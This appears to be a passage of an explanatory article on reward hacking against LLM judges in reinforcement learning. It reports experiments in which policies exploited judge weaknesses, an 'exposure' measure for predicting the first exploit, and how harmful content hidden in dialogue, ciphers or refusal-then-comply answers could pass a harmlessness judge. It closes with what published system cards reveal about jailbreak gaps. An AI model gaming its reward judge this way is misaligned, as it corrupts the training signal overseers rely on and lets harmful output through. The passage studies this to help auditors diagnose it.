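A judge's overall accuracy was worse than guessing at predicting whether it would be exploited. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited with all three seeds on hard problems, while another with an accuracy of 0.933 was exploited with only one.

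Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training. In four runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of them. In the other six, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, and exposure was correct every time. But exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

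For harmlessness, the corresponding figure would be the share of responses that are harmful and in a given style, multiplied by the share of those that the judge passes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3% of a policy's responses hide a working method in dialogue and the judge passes 60% of them, while 0.1% hide one in a cipher and the judge passes them all. With 256 responses per step, exposure is 4.6 for the dialogue and 0.26 for the cipher. An audit of the judge alone would rank the cipher first, but the developer should fix the dialogue problem first.

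The predictions would probably be less accurate for harmlessness. The policy seldom finds the right answer to a hard maths problem, so fooling the judge may be its only way to earn reward, whereas it can earn full reward on a harmful request by refusing. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of responses initially and each accepted trick got a large advantage. None occurred on easy problems, where those judges initially accepted about two thirds of responses.

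A policy that already refuses most harmful requests is closer to the easy case. If it nearly always answers a new jailbreak, the situation is closer to the hard case, because a harmful answer that the judge fails to flag may be the only response in its group to earn reward.

The maths experiments had a reliable answer key, whereas a harmlessness audit needs people to label the responses. The experiments also used one small policy and known, planted patterns, but a way of hiding harm may vary too much in wording for a simple rule to detect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a partial alternative, an automated detector that looks for exploitation in the raw training responses to open-ended tasks.

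### What an outsider can tell

Someone outside the company can usually only reproduce the failure, which is the first step of the procedure. The other steps require the training prompts, the stored responses and the judge. Recent system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, give part of this information.

For the fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), automated attackers wrote the prompts, and half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A much lower score on that half than on the other would point to a prompt gap. The attackers in the multi-turn tests were also held out, and OpenAI describes them as "quite different" from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models against these multi-turn attackers, which suggests that its training carries over to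 new attacks.

But a held-out attacker may use a family of attacks that was in the training set. The card's sections on training and jailbreaks don't list the attack families among the safety prompts or give error rates for the graders. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show which gap, if either, explains the remaining 8.5%.

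Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. According to the card, post-training aimed to match the model's behaviour to the values in Claude's constitution, and paid workers contributed preferences, safety evaluations and adversarial tests. That description is too general to connect the higher rate with either gap.

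Outsiders can still gather clues from a model's responses. If a model resists many attacks but fails on those written in one unusual cipher, its training prompts may not have included that cipher. If it often opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful content, the judge used in training may have mistaken such answers for refusals. Neither clue is decisive, because a judge can also misread the cipher, and a model can refuse and then comply without having been rewarded for it.

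Without publishing its attacks, a developer could make failures much easier for outsiders to diagnose. For each attack family, it could report the number of training prompts, the share of groups whose grades differed, and the judge's pass rates on responses that people had labelled safe or harmful. An auditor with access to the stored responses could check these figures without retraining the model. The figures would usually be enough to identify the more likely gap, though only retraining could confirm it.
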